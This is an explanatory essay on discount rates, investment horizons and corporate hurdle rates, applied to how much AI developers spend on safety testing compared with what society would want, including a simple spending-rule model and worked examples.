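# Discount rates and investment horizons of AI developers and the public

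## Discount rates, horizons and the rule for spending on safety

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a person, company or government marks down a future cost or benefit when comparing it with one today. Finance departments use discount rates to choose between projects, and governments use them to judge roads, hospitals and regulations. For AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the rate also affects the choice of how much to spend now to make a harm less likely later.

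Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. It can release the model at once, or it can first pay to test whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and to build safeguards if it would. The developer would pay this year, while the harm may come years later or never, and most of it would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Developers face this choice in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, so developers largely decide for themselves how much to spend.

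### Present value

To compare sums at different dates, economists convert each into its present value, which is what the future sum is worth today:

PV = F / (1 + r)^T

Here F is the future sum, r the yearly discount rate and T the number of years. A harm that would cost $10 million in ten years has a present value of $9.05 million at 1 percent, $5.08 million at 7 percent and about $725,000 at 30 percent. Someone who discounts at 1 percent would therefore pay up to $9 million today to be sure of avoiding the harm, while someone who discounts at 30 percent would pay less than a tenth of that. Because the rate compounds, the present value falls sharply as the harm gets further away. If the same harm were thirty years away, the person discounting at 30 percent would pay only about $3,800.

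The rates below are real rates, meaning that they come on top of inflation, except where the text calls them nominal.

### What a private rate contains

To set a discount rate, a company usually starts from its cost of capital, the yearly return that its lenders and shareholders require. The reasoning is that shareholders could have invested their money elsewhere, so a project inside the company has to match the return they gave up.

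That return has two parts: compensation for waiting, which the yield on safe government bonds measures fairly well, and a premium for risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the UK Treasury commissioned from two economists, supplies figures that can be combined into a British example. In June 2026 inflation-linked government bonds yielded 1.7 percent at ten years and 2.2 percent at twenty. The equity premium, the extra return shareholders expect over safe bonds, was about 5 percent. Adding this premium to the bond yield gives a real cost of capital of about 7 percent for a company of average risk that raises all its money from shareholders.

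Investors do not charge this premium for uncertainty as such. A shareholder who owns a little of everything can shrug off a misfortune that hits one company alone. What shareholders want payment for is the chance of losing money just when everybody else is losing it too. Finance textbooks measure that exposure by beta, the degree to which an investment's returns move with the market as a whole. A company with a beta of 1.5 would face a premium of 7.5 percent instead of 5, and a total of about 9.5 percent. (The measure is imperfect: Freeman and Groom note that betas predict required returns less well than the theory implies.)

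Far higher discount rates, such as the 30 percent above, are used for young companies without profits. Part of such a rate may be an estimate of the chance that the company fails before it pays anyone back, which is separate from how much anyone minds waiting.

### What a social rate contains

A social discount rate is the rate recommended or used for decisions on behalf of the whole public. The standard way to build one is the Ramsey rule:

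r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare is discounted only because it comes later. The second is the wealth effect. If consumption per person grows at g a year, people in the future will be richer, and an extra pound will do less for them than for someone today. The elasticity η determines how much less. The value of an extra pound to someone with consumption c is c^(−η), so with η = 1.25 a pound counts about 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone who consumes half as much.

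Freeman and Groom recommend δ = 0.5 percent, η = 1.25 and g = 1.5 percent for Britain. At that growth rate, people will be about 16 percent richer in ten years, which cuts the value of a pound received then to 83 pence. Ten years of pure time preference at 0.5 percent a year takes off another 5 percent, leaving 79 pence. Discounting at the rule's rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 = 2.375 percent a year gives the same answer.

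They then subtract half a percentage point, because the small chance of a very deep slump makes safe savings more valuable today, and arrive at 1.875 percent. They round this up to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice. They also warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally.

Philosophers disagree about δ. Some set it at zero because a person's pain is no smaller if it happens in 2060. Others set it slightly above zero, and Freeman and Groom keep 0.5 percent, though they admit that there is little good evidence on what the public wants. For AI, g may matter more. If AI raised growth to, say, 10 percent a year, the same formula would give a discount rate of 13 percent, well above most companies' cost of capital today. If AI caused a catastrophe, g would be negative and the discount rate might be too. Using a rate of 2 percent means assuming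 that the future will look roughly like the past.

### What economists recommend and governments prescribe

For *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts about the social discount rate and its separate components. The median answer for the risk-free rate was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. The working version gave a mean of 2.27 percent and a range from 0 to 10 percent. So individual economists disagree widely about the best rate, but much less about which rates are acceptable. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a rate. Freeman and Groom worked on both this survey and the British review, so the 2 percent figures from the two are not independent findings, though the review also draws on bond yields and newer responses.

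Official discount rates have recently moved in opposite directions on the two sides of the Atlantic. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the method for evaluating regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 edition has two rates: 3 percent for effects on people's consumption and 7 percent for effects on private investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent, which declined gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in the distant future. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the new edition in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group critical of the reversal, traces it to President Trump's Executive Order 14192 and describes how the Environmental Protection Agency has since told its staff to change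 the rate they use.

A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal programmes. OMB's director also revoked its 2023 version and reinstated the 1992 one (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Each year OMB publishes a list of rates that forecast the Treasury's borrowing costs and could easily be mistaken for social discount rates. For 2026, the nominal rates run from 3.4 percent at three years to 4.1 percent at thirty (OMB, 2026). Agencies use them for questions like whether to lease or buy a building, but OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* rules them out for regulations and for benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

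Britain cut its discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in 2026. The old rate combined 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (η was then 1) and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. According to HM Treasury, it fell to 3.0 percent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 percent after that. Freeman and Groom delivered their review in June 2026 and advised 3 percent for the first thirty years, combining a 2 percent risk-free rate with 1 percent for the ordinary risk of public projects. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September that the Treasury would adopt the 3 percent figure, and the change came with the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The rate appears in HM Treasury's manual, *The Green Book* (2013), last revised on 28 October 2026. Departments must follow the manual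 for significant public spending and should use it for regulations, so it would shape the official case for or against a British rule on AI safety testing.

| Real rate | Where it comes from | $10 million due in 10 years | $10 million due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom, for "social insurance" projects | $8.62 million | $6.40 million |
| 2% | Median expert in Drupp and colleagues; US regulations under the 2023 edition | $8.20 million | $5.52 million |
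| 3% | UK standard rate from 2026; lower US rate | $7.44 million | $4.12 million |
| 7% | Higher US rate; rough cost of equity for an average company | $5.08 million | $1.31 million |

Discount rates that fall over longer horizons, as the British ones do after thirty years, follow from uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is either 1 percent or 5 percent, with even odds. Averaging the two present values of a sum due in ten years gives the same result as a single rate of 2.8 percent. For a sum due in a hundred years, the equivalent rate is 1.7 percent, because at 5 percent the sum is worth almost nothing today and the 1 percent case makes up nearly the whole average. This decline matters for nuclear waste but changes little for AI harms that people expect within a decade or two.

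### How much of the gap is impatience

The discount gap is the difference between a developer's discount rate and the social discount rate. For a company with a 7 percent cost of capital, the gap is five percentage points if the social rate is the median expert's 2 percent, and zero if it is 7 percent, the higher of the US government's two official rates. An analyst who uses the official rates will therefore get a different gap depending on which of the two they pick.

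Almost all of those five points are a risk premium. Safe bonds pay about 2 percent, which is also the rate the economists recommend for society, so people who lend to governments are about as patient as the planner in the Ramsey rule. Freeman and Groom make the general point that a risk-free government rate is not comparable with a company's cost of capital, which includes compensation for risk. They think people commonly overstate the gap between market and social rates, at least under present conditions.

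If so, the charge that developers discount the future too heavily needs qualifying. The premium compensates shareholders for projects that pay badly in bad times. Safety work prevents losses, so its payoff is largest when things would otherwise have gone very wrong. Freeman and Groom recommend a negative premium of half a percentage point for public projects of this kind, which gives a discount rate of 1.5 percent. They have in mind pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. Extending the idea to AI is an inference. It is reasonable if the feared disaster would impoverish society as a whole, but weaker if the harm would mostly occur in worlds where AI had already made everyone much richer, because people could then bear the loss more easily.

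By the same logic, a developer should not automatically apply its company-wide 7 percent to safety work, even in its shareholders' interest. This argument does not depend on the claim that companies demand returns above their cost of capital. Companies could reply that when a developer cannot raise all the money it wants, it must take each safety dollar from another use, and if that use would have earned 30 percent, the dollar's opportunity cost is 30 percent.

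It is doubtful that any standard discount rate suits the largest AI risks. For "transformational" projects, which may change the growth rate of the economy itself, Freeman and Groom recommend analysing welfare directly instead of taking a discount rate from a schedule. Writing about the environment, they also say that irreversible losses such as extinction call for methods that put a value on keeping options open. A present value is most reliable for harms that leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged.

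### Horizons and beliefs

A developer without a high discount rate may still spend little on safety if its investment horizon is short. An investment horizon is the time within which an investor, manager or voter expects to be paid, judged or replaced. A manager who discounts at 7 percent a year but answers for the company indefinitely gives a harm five years away 71 percent of its full weight. A manager who does not discount, but who will leave in three years and cares only about what happens before then, gives the same harm no weight.

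Horizons can also be uncertain. Suppose a manager has a 10 percent chance of losing the job in any year, and so about a 35 percent chance of still having it in ten years. The 10 percent is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. In a formula, it has the same effect as a discount rate of about 11 percent, although the manager may be perfectly patient.

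A short horizon does not always lead investors to neglect later risks. An investor who plans to sell in three years still has a reason to care about a disaster in year ten if the prospect of it would lower the price a buyer will pay for the company. This incentive exists only if the buyer sees the danger, and it covers only the harm that the company itself would pay for.

Safety spending also depends on a developer's beliefs about when a harm will come and whether it will come at all. A developer that discounts at 7 percent and expects a harm in ten years gives it a weight of 0.51, the same weight as one that discounts at 2 percent and expects it in 34 years. An outsider who sees only their safety budgets could not tell whether a developer has a high discount rate or expects the harm later, although a high rate and a mistaken forecast need different remedies. Forecasts can differ widely because,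 as Bengio and colleagues stress, AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly.

### The spending rule

A small model keeps these explanations separate. Let p0 be the chance of the harm if the developer spends nothing extra on safety, and let x be what it spends. Risk falls with spending like this:

p(x) = p0·exp(−kx)

The constant k measures how effectively spending reduces risk. Each additional 0.69/k dollars halves the remaining risk, so earlier dollars reduce risk more than later ones.

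If the harm happens, it happens T years from now and costs everyone together L. The developer bears only a fraction λ of this, through damages, lost customers or the collapse of its own business. The externality is the rest, (1 − λ)·L. A developer that looks only to its own money chooses x to minimise its bill plus the present value of its own expected loss:

x + p(x)·λ·L/(1+r)^T

Raising x by a dollar adds a dollar to the first term and takes k·p(x)·λ·L/(1+r)^T off the second. The developer stops where the two are equal:

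k·p0·exp(−kx)·λ·L/(1+r)^T = 1

Solving for x gives

x* = (1/k)·ln[k·p0·λ·L/(1+r)^T]

The expression in square brackets is the discounted loss that the developer would avoid by spending its first dollar on safety. If it is 1 or less, the logarithm is zero or negative, so x* = 0 because spending cannot be negative. This can happen because the developer thinks p0 is tiny, because safety work achieves little per dollar, because others would bear the loss, or because the harm is distant and the developer's discount rate is high.

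For society the sum is the same with two substitutions. λ becomes 1, since everyone's losses count, and the social rate r_S takes the place of the developer's rate r_D. Call the resulting amount x_S and the developer's own choice x_D. Under-investment in safety is spending below x_S, the point at which another dollar would avert exactly a dollar of discounted expected harm to everyone. When both amounts are above zero and the two sides agree on the facts, the shortfall is

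x_S − x_D = (1/k)·{ln(1/λ) + T·ln[(1+r_D)/(1+r_S)]}

The first term in the curly brackets comes from losses that fall on others. The second comes from the discount gap and grows in proportion to the number of years until the harm. If the harm is close, even a large gap adds little. If the developer bears the whole loss, the first term disappears, leaving only the second. A disagreement about the facts adds another term. A developer that believes the risk is half what it really is spends 0.69/k too little for that reason alone, and one that overestimates the risk may spend too much.

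Substituting x* into the formula for risk gives a remaining chance of harm of (1+r)^T/(k·λ·L), which does not depend on p0. A developer with a more dangerous model therefore spends more than one with a safer model, but if both spend something, they stop at the same level of remaining risk. That level depends on the discount rate, the delay, the share of the loss and the price of safety.

The model assumes that the harm has a single known date, and it leaves out rivals and whatever the public loses while waiting for a useful product. Nobody has measured k reliably. Safety work may also require large, indivisible projects, and some risk may remain however much a developer spends. In that case the rule still holds if p0 stands for the removable part of the risk. The model also leaves out safety work that pays for itself because customers want reliable systems. A developer would do that work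 whatever its discount rate, so a large safety budget alone is weak evidence of how much weight the company gives to harms far in the future.

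## The view that developers discount future harm too steeply

Under the spending rule, a developer that will eventually pay the full cost of a harm still spends too little today if its discount rate is higher than society's. Two law professors, Greenfield and Partnoy (2025), make this argument about companies in general in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*. Their examples are aircraft, electric scooters, medicines and carbon emissions, and they do not discuss AI. Extending their argument to AI developers is an inference, and it holds only if developers weigh a future catastrophe the way these companies weigh a future lawsuit.

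### The argument and the Boeing example

Courts and regulators usually deal with an externality by making the company pay, through damages, fines or taxes. On the textbook view, a company that expects to pay for the whole harm will take the right amount of care. Greenfield and Partnoy object that a company chooses its precautions now but pays later, so it discounts the future bill at a rate based on its cost of capital. Society would use a lower rate, which gives the same bill a higher present value. Greenfield and Partnoy call the difference between the two present values a discounted externality, and it remains even when the law makes the company pay for all the harm. Executives can create one without being greedy or irrational, because they are only applying the method that finance courses teach.

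Greenfield and Partnoy's main example is Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. They imagine the company's managers ten years earlier, aware that the crashes would happen and certain that Boeing would bear the full cost. They value each life at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, which makes a loss of $3.46 billion. Discounted at 7 percent, the present value is $1.76 billion, which they round down to $1.7 billion. At 1 percent, the rate they assume for society, it is $3.1 billion. Society would therefore want Boeing to spend up to $3.1 billion to prevent the crashes, but Boeing would spend no more than $1.7 billion.

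The $1.4 billion in between is the upper limit of the deadweight loss (value lost to everyone), though they describe it as the loss itself. If a redesign that prevented both crashes cost $1 billion, Boeing would pay for it at either rate. If it cost $2 billion, Boeing would refuse, and society would forgo a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

The loss is smaller still when a company can buy safety in small amounts, as in the spending rule. Suppose each additional $100 million spent on safety halves the remaining risk. With a ten-year delay and the two rates above, Boeing would spend $83 million less than society would want and leave 78 percent more risk. Society's net loss would be about $29 million after counting the $83 million Boeing saves.

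The size of the gap also depends on the discount rates. If society discounts at 2 percent, the median expert's figure, the crashes have a present value of $2.84 billion and the gap shrinks to $1.1 billion. The US government's higher rate of 7 percent would close the gap, but Greenfield and Partnoy reject it because it makes a $100 benefit a century away worth twelve cents. They call 7 percent conservative for the company and cite an estimate of about 10 percent for Boeing's cost of capital in 2024. However, that estimate includes inflation, and a fixed value of $10 million per life should be discounted at a real rate. With inflation at 2.5 percent, Boeing's real rate is a little over 7 percent.

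### Start-ups and venture capital rates

The higher a company's cost of capital, the less weight it gives to a future lawsuit. Greenfield and Partnoy compare a mature company that discounts at 7 percent with a start-up that discounts at 30 percent. A $10 million judgment due in five years has a present value of just over $7 million for the mature company and $2.7 million for the start-up. If selling a dangerous product would earn $4 million today and lead to that judgment, the sale would be worthwhile only for the start-up.

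Venture capitalists, who finance young companies in exchange for shares, typically use discount rates of 30 to 70 percent, and commonly 50 to 70 percent at the start-up stage. Greenfield and Partnoy suggest that this may explain why start-ups such as Bird and Spin, rather than established companies, first dominated the market for rental scooters, which injure riders and pedestrians. They generalise that the riskier a product is, the more likely it is to come from a company with a high discount rate. This is a conjecture. Start-ups also pioneer plenty of harmless products, and the article does not compare these with the risky ones.

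Much of a 50 percent rate covers the chance of failure, because venture capitalists usually apply it to a forecast of what the company will earn if its plan works. If investors want an expected return of r and the company has a yearly chance h of failing, the rate R that they apply to the success forecast satisfies

1 + R = (1 + r)/(1 − h)

If a company's annual discount rate (r) is 15 percent and its annual chance of ceasing to exist (h) is 23 percent, its combined discount rate (R) is about 50 percent. Such a company has a 27 percent chance of existing in five years, and it values a court judgment due then at about 13 percent of face value. The delay alone would reduce that value to 50 percent, and the rest of the reduction comes from the chance that the company will no longer exist when the judgment is due.

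In that case, the people who were hurt bear the harm. Greenfield and Partnoy point out that a rider injured by a bankrupt scooter company has nobody to sue. But their central claim is about companies that pay in full, which excludes a company that expects to escape its debts by failing. Much of the start-up example therefore belongs under the share of the loss the company bears, λ, rather than under the discount gap. The distinction matters for AI because some leading developers relied on venture capital as they grew. An analyst who uses a 50 percent venture rate as the developer's discount rate and also sets λ low because the developer might go bankrupt counts the same risk twice.

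### Damages, subsidies and mandates

If companies discount too steeply, courts could compensate by raising damages. Greenfield and Partnoy call the addition a "kicker". A $10 million loss ten years away has a present value to society of $9.05 million at 1 percent. For a company that discounts at 7 percent to feel the same weight today, it must expect to pay 9.05 × 1.07^10, or $17.8 million. (They round to $9 million along the way and report $17 million.) In general, a court would multiply the harm by

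[(1 + r_D)/(1 + r_S)]^T

where r_D is the company's rate, r_S is society's and T is the number of years between the decision and the harm. The multiplier climbs quickly as the company's rate rises, even over five years:

| Company's discount rate | Present value of a $10 million award due in 5 years | Award needed to match society's 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $7.1 million | $13.3 million |
| 30% | $2.7 million | $35.3 million |
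| 50% | $1.3 million | $72.3 million |
| 70% | $0.7 million | $135.1 million |

The last rows show the remedy's limits. An award of thirteen times the harm would not deter a start-up that could not pay the original $10 million. A court would also have to establish which discount rate the company had used and when it made the careless decision, and a company whose records showed 30 percent hurdle rates would have good reason to get rid of them.

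Subsidies are the second remedy. Greenfield and Partnoy imagine a precaution that would save a life in ten years. Saving that life is worth about $5 million to the company and $9 million to society today. The government borrows $6 million and pays the company to take the precaution, leaving society $3 million better off. They call this "time-horizon arbitrage" because the government profits from having a lower discount rate than the company. But if the precaution costs $6 million and the company would gain $5 million from avoiding its own liability, a payment of $1 million is enough to persuade it. To pay only that much, the government must know what the company would have done without the money, which the company has an incentive to understate.

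Greenfield and Partnoy think the case for mandates is stronger where subsidies lack political support and courts will not raise damages, because the discount gap is built into financial markets and will not close by itself. They make the same point about climate change, where nobody can trace a particular death to a particular company's emissions, so damages deter very little. For AI, the nearest equivalents of such mandates would be compulsory tests or safeguards before release. Some AI harms might also be hard to trace, for instance if several models could have helped the same attacker.

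Greenfield and Partnoy also look for remedies inside the company. A board could set up a safety committee and tell it to apply a low discount rate to lives. Judges could be stricter with directors who neglect risks to life, as Delaware's courts have begun to be, including in the 737 MAX litigation. But boards avoid discussing such risks explicitly because the minutes may end up in court, so they suggest laws to shield these discussions. That reluctance also means there is very little direct evidence of how companies discount future deaths. Researchers have mostly studied how companies discount ordinary investments.

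### The rates companies use for investments

A hurdle rate is the minimum return a company demands before it approves a project. In theory it should equal the cost of capital. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, asked the chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies about their hurdle rates in the autumn of 1990. The average was 12.2 percent after inflation, distinctly above shareholders' average return over the previous half-century and far above the return on debt. The executives also believed their companies had shorter horizons than their main competitors in Europe and Asia.

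The pattern persisted after interest rates fell. CFO (2017), a trade publication, reported a median hurdle rate of 12 percent and a median cost of capital of 9.8 percent in a Duke University survey of 306 finance executives.

Surveys like these reach different companies each time and depend on what respondents choose to write down. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, instead searched about 400,000 transcripts of calls that listed companies held with investors and analysts from 2002 to 2021. A team of assistants read 74,000 paragraphs in which a manager might have named a rate. On a 2014 call, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent. The final data include 2,728 discount rates from 1,284 companies, most of them large. These rates averaged 15.7 percent, while managers' perceived cost of capital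 averaged 8.4 percent.

More than half of that seven-point difference comes from bookkeeping, so it supports Greenfield and Partnoy less strongly than it appears to. Many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. In the 15 percent of cases where Gormsen and Huber could be sure the forecast included all overhead, the average discount rate was 11.5 percent. This figure is better for comparison with a future liability, because a company doesn't need to recover head-office costs from a lawsuit. Subtracting about 2 percent for inflation leaves a real rate of a little over 9 percent, somewhat above the 7 percent in the Boeing example.

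The remaining three points are a real difference that affects investment. When the gap between a company's discount rate and its cost of capital widens by one point, its investment rate over the following year is 0.8 points lower. Companies are also slow to adjust their discount rates. A one-point change in the cost of capital has no visible effect on the discount rate within two years and moves it by only a quarter of a point after three or four. So discount rates stayed high as capital became cheaper. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), a later summary of the same research, puts the average American gap at 3 points in 2002 and 5 points in 2020.

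Managers on the calls defended high, stable discount rates as a way to stop executives from using shareholders' money to expand the company for its own sake. This reasoning makes some sense for a new factory, whose sponsors tend to exaggerate its sales, but little for safety spending if its sponsors usually underestimate the harm it would prevent. A company that evaluates every funding request the same way will still apply the same rate to both.

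### Short-termism and its sceptics

The complaint that companies discount too steeply often appears alongside a separate complaint that they are short-termist, meaning that managers and investors focus on the next few quarters more than is good even for shareholders. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 American financial executives. Eighty percent said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay a new project to do so, even at a small cost in value. Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues (2014) report similar pressure in a survey for the consultancy McKinsey and a Canadian pension fund, in which 79 percent of executives and directors felt most pressure to deliver results within two years or less. Safety testing resembles maintenance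 in that a manager can postpone it without anyone outside noticing. But survey answers about hypothetical choices are weaker evidence than records of companies' actual decisions.

Share prices can be used to test whether investors are short-sighted without relying on what managers say. In *The Short Long*, a 2011 Bank of England speech, Haldane and Davies asked whether investors discount companies' distant profits more than is rational. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, they studied more than 600 British and American companies from 1980 to 2009 and concluded that investors do. The Bank's release gives an example in which a payment 50 years away keeps more than 1 percent of its face value under rational discounting, which implies a yearly rate below about 10 percent. Under the short-sighted discounting they describe, a payment loses over 99 percent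 of its value within 25 years, which implies a rate above 20 percent. Greenfield and Partnoy cite a study by Sampson and Shi, which found that investors discounted American companies' future cash flows more and more heavily over three decades.

In *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?*, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, criticizes Haldane and Davies for assuming that savers want the same yearly return whether they lend for one year or for twenty. If savers want a higher yearly return for tying up their money longer, investors who discount distant profits heavily are passing on that demand. The objection is sound, but only a large premium for long commitments would double the yearly rate.

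Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that American companies are too focused on the short term. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he observes that critics have made this complaint for decades. If companies had been turning down good long-term projects all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but they had risen to near-record levels relative to the economy. Venture capital funds should also have earned consistently high returns from the projects that listed companies neglected, and he finds no sign that they did. The legal scholar Mark Roe adds, in *Missing the Target* (2022), that research spending has grown and that stock markets have put enormous values on technology companies whose profits are expected far in the future.

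Kaplan's evidence on profits is less decisive than it looks, because companies can earn high profits even when their hurdle rates are too high. Gormsen and Huber find that discount rates rose furthest above the cost of capital at companies with market power. Such companies can turn down worthwhile projects and stay very profitable, because no competitor takes the projects up. By 2019, American companies' investment had fallen short of what standard theory predicted by about a fifth of the capital stock, and the widening gap between discount rates and the cost of capital accounts for most of the shortfall.

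Even if Kaplan is right, he does not answer Greenfield and Partnoy. He asks whether companies fail their shareholders, whereas they describe companies that serve their shareholders well and still take too little care. A company with perfectly patient managers and a 7 percent cost of capital would pass Kaplan's test but still take too little care by their standard. Likewise, evidence that executives cut maintenance to meet a quarterly target does little to support Greenfield and Partnoy, because the fault there is a short investment horizon, which a lower cost of capital would not fix.

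Roe objects that harm to outsiders does not by itself show that a company undervalues the future. A factory's owners could plan for the next fifty years and still dump waste in a river, as long as people downstream bore the cost. Greenfield and Partnoy could accept this, because they assume that the company pays. In real cases, though, an observer sees only the harm and has to work out whether the company undervalued the future or left others to bear the cost.

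### The rate that suits a liability

The weakest point in Greenfield and Partnoy's case is the step from a company's cost of capital to the rate at which it should discount a future loss. They defend this step by appealing to opportunity cost, arguing that a company facing a $10 million loss in ten years should pay no more than about $5 million to prevent it, because it could instead invest $5 million at 7 percent and use the proceeds to cover the loss.

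But 7 percent is an average return on risky investments, and the company owes the $10 million whatever its investments do. Suppose it puts $5.08 million into shares with an expected return of 7 percent and volatility of 16 percent a year, roughly that of a broad stock market. On average it will have $10 million after ten years. Because a few very good outcomes raise that average, the chance of ending with less than $10 million is about 60 percent under the usual statistical assumptions. To be sure of having the money, the company would have to buy $8.2 million of safe bonds paying 2 percent.

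Under finance theory's principle of superposition, as stated by Summers (1986) in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, a stream of payments has the same value however it is divided, so each part should be discounted at a rate suited to its own risk. A company's cost of capital suits projects that share the ups and downs of its business, but a lawsuit over a crash may have little to do with them. If the lawsuit's expected cost is the same in booms and slumps, the right rate is the risk-free one. At 2 percent, Boeing's managers would have valued the crashes at $2.84 billion. That equals society's figure if society also discounts at 2 percent, and is only $0.3 billion short if society discounts at 1 percent. Using the risk-free rate therefore removes nearly all of the $1.4 billion shortfall in the original example.

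Liabilities that fall due in bad times should be discounted at an even lower rate, and others at a higher one. An AI developer with twice as many customers might have twice as many accidents, in which case its expected damages would rise and fall with its revenue. A rate close to the company's own cost of capital could be right for such damages. But if the whole economy were richer too, society's rate would also be higher, so the gap between the two rates would not necessarily reopen.

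Greenfield and Partnoy are probably wrong that rational management causes all of the shortfall. A well-advised board acting only for diversified shareholders would discount most accident liabilities at close to the government bond yield, though actual boards may not be well advised.

### Whether companies follow the theory

Summers tested this in 1985 by surveying companies about how they discount the tax deductions they get for buying equipment. When a company buys a machine, tax law lets it deduct part of the price from its taxable income each year. A profitable company can count on these deductions almost as surely as on interest from the Treasury, so Summers reckoned it should discount them at no more than 5 percent before adjusting for inflation. He wrote to the chief financial officers of the 200 largest companies in the Fortune 500 and received 95 usable replies. About 94 percent of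 respondents discounted all of a project's cash flows at one rate, whether safe or risky. The median rate they applied to the tax deductions was 15 percent, and answers ranged from 8 to 30 percent.

He rejected the defence that companies might unknowingly behave as if they followed the theory. Managers adopt these calculations because they do not trust their intuitions, and competition puts little pressure on a company to discount tax deductions correctly.

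The survey is forty years old and concerns future gains. Still, a near-certain tax deduction resembles a well-understood liability in the respect that matters, since neither depends much on the company's sales. If companies discounted these deductions at 15 percent, some probably discounted well-understood liabilities at that rate too.

Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015) studied corporate investment in *The WACC Fallacy* (WACC stands for weighted average cost of capital). A conglomerate that applies one discount rate to every division requires too high a return from its safe divisions and too low a return from its risky ones. It would therefore be expected to invest too little in the safe divisions and too much in the risky ones. They measured each division's risk by its beta relative to that of the whole company and found that investment rose with relative risk, as predicted. Companies make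 the same mistake in takeovers when a safe company overpays for a riskier target by valuing it at its own low rate. Krüger and colleagues estimate that the loss averages about 0.7 percent of the buyer's market value.

Nobody has run this test on safety departments. If the pattern extends to them, a single company-wide discount rate would undervalue safety work more than most other activities, because safety work has less market risk than an ordinary division.

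Most of the companies in Gormsen and Huber's data use just one discount rate, but companies can use more than one. Many companies in Summers's survey varied the rate between divisions or locations, and since 2016 some of the largest energy companies have used a lower rate for renewable power than for oil and gas. An AI developer could likewise assign its safety work its own rate. Insurance could also help, since Greenfield and Partnoy note that it can turn a future cost into a premium that the company pays today.

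The evidence from practice therefore supports much of Greenfield and Partnoy's conclusion, but for a different reason. The excess discounting looks largely like an error that also costs shareholders money, so they have a reason to want it corrected. This explanation also makes the damages kicker riskier to apply to all companies. Suppose a company already discounts its liabilities properly at 2 percent, and the kicker raises its bill for a $10 million harm in ten years to $17.8 million. The present value of that bill is $14.6 million, compared with the $9.05 million that Greenfield and Partnoy want companies to take into account, so the company will take too much care.

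A less delicate remedy is to change the timing of incentives. Summers pointed out that if companies discount at 15 percent and the government borrows for much less, a tax break paid at once encourages more investment per dollar of public money than one spread over years. The same reasoning applies to safety incentives. A government that can borrow at 2 percent is indifferent between paying a developer $1 million now and $1.22 million in ten years, but a developer that discounts at 7 percent values the later payment at only $620,000 today. Penalties also have less effect the later they fall due. Rules that require a developer to act before release avoid the problem, whether its high discount rate is an error or reflects a true cost.

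For AI, the size of this effect depends mostly on how far off the harm is and which discount rate the developer applies. Suppose the harm is five years away, the developer will pay for it in full, and the social rate is 2 percent. Under the spending rule, a developer that discounts at 7 percent leaves 27 percent more risk than society would want. At a little over 9 percent, the real equivalent of Gormsen and Huber's 11.5 percent, it leaves about 41 percent more. At 30 percent, it leaves 3.4 times as much risk as society would want.

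## The view that rivalry and unshared losses matter more than impatience

Those figures assume that the developer pays for the whole harm, which no company could do after a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so once the company is worthless, the rest of the damage falls on other people. A developer could care about the 2030s as much as about today and still spend far too little on safety, because it would count only a small part of the loss and would worry that a rival might profit from any delay for safety.

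### The two gaps compared

Some round numbers show how much each cause might matter. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage in ten years if nobody spends anything extra on safety. Let k be 1 per billion dollars, so that each additional $690 million halves the remaining risk. Society discounts at 2 percent. The developer bears 1 percent of the loss, or $100 billion, and discounts at 15 percent, which is between the roughly 9 percent that large companies seem to use and the 30 percent or more used in venture capital. All these figures are illustrative, especially k.

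Putting them into the spending rule gives, in billions of dollars:

x_S = ln(0.1 × 10,000 / 1.02^10) = ln 820 = 6.7

x_D = ln(0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 / 1.15^10) = ln 2.47 = 0.9

Changing one thing at a time separates the two causes:

| Developer | Spending if the harm is 10 years away | Risk left | Spending if the harm is 3 years away | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss, discounts at 2% (society's choice) | $6.7 billion | 0.012% | $6.8 billion | 0.011% |
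| Bears the whole loss, discounts at 15% | $5.5 billion | 0.040% | $6.5 billion | 0.015% |
| Bears 1% of the loss, discounts at 2% | $2.1 billion | 1.2% | $2.2 billion | 1.1% |
| Bears 1% of the loss, discounts at 15% | $0.9 billion | 4.0% | $1.9 billion | 1.5% |

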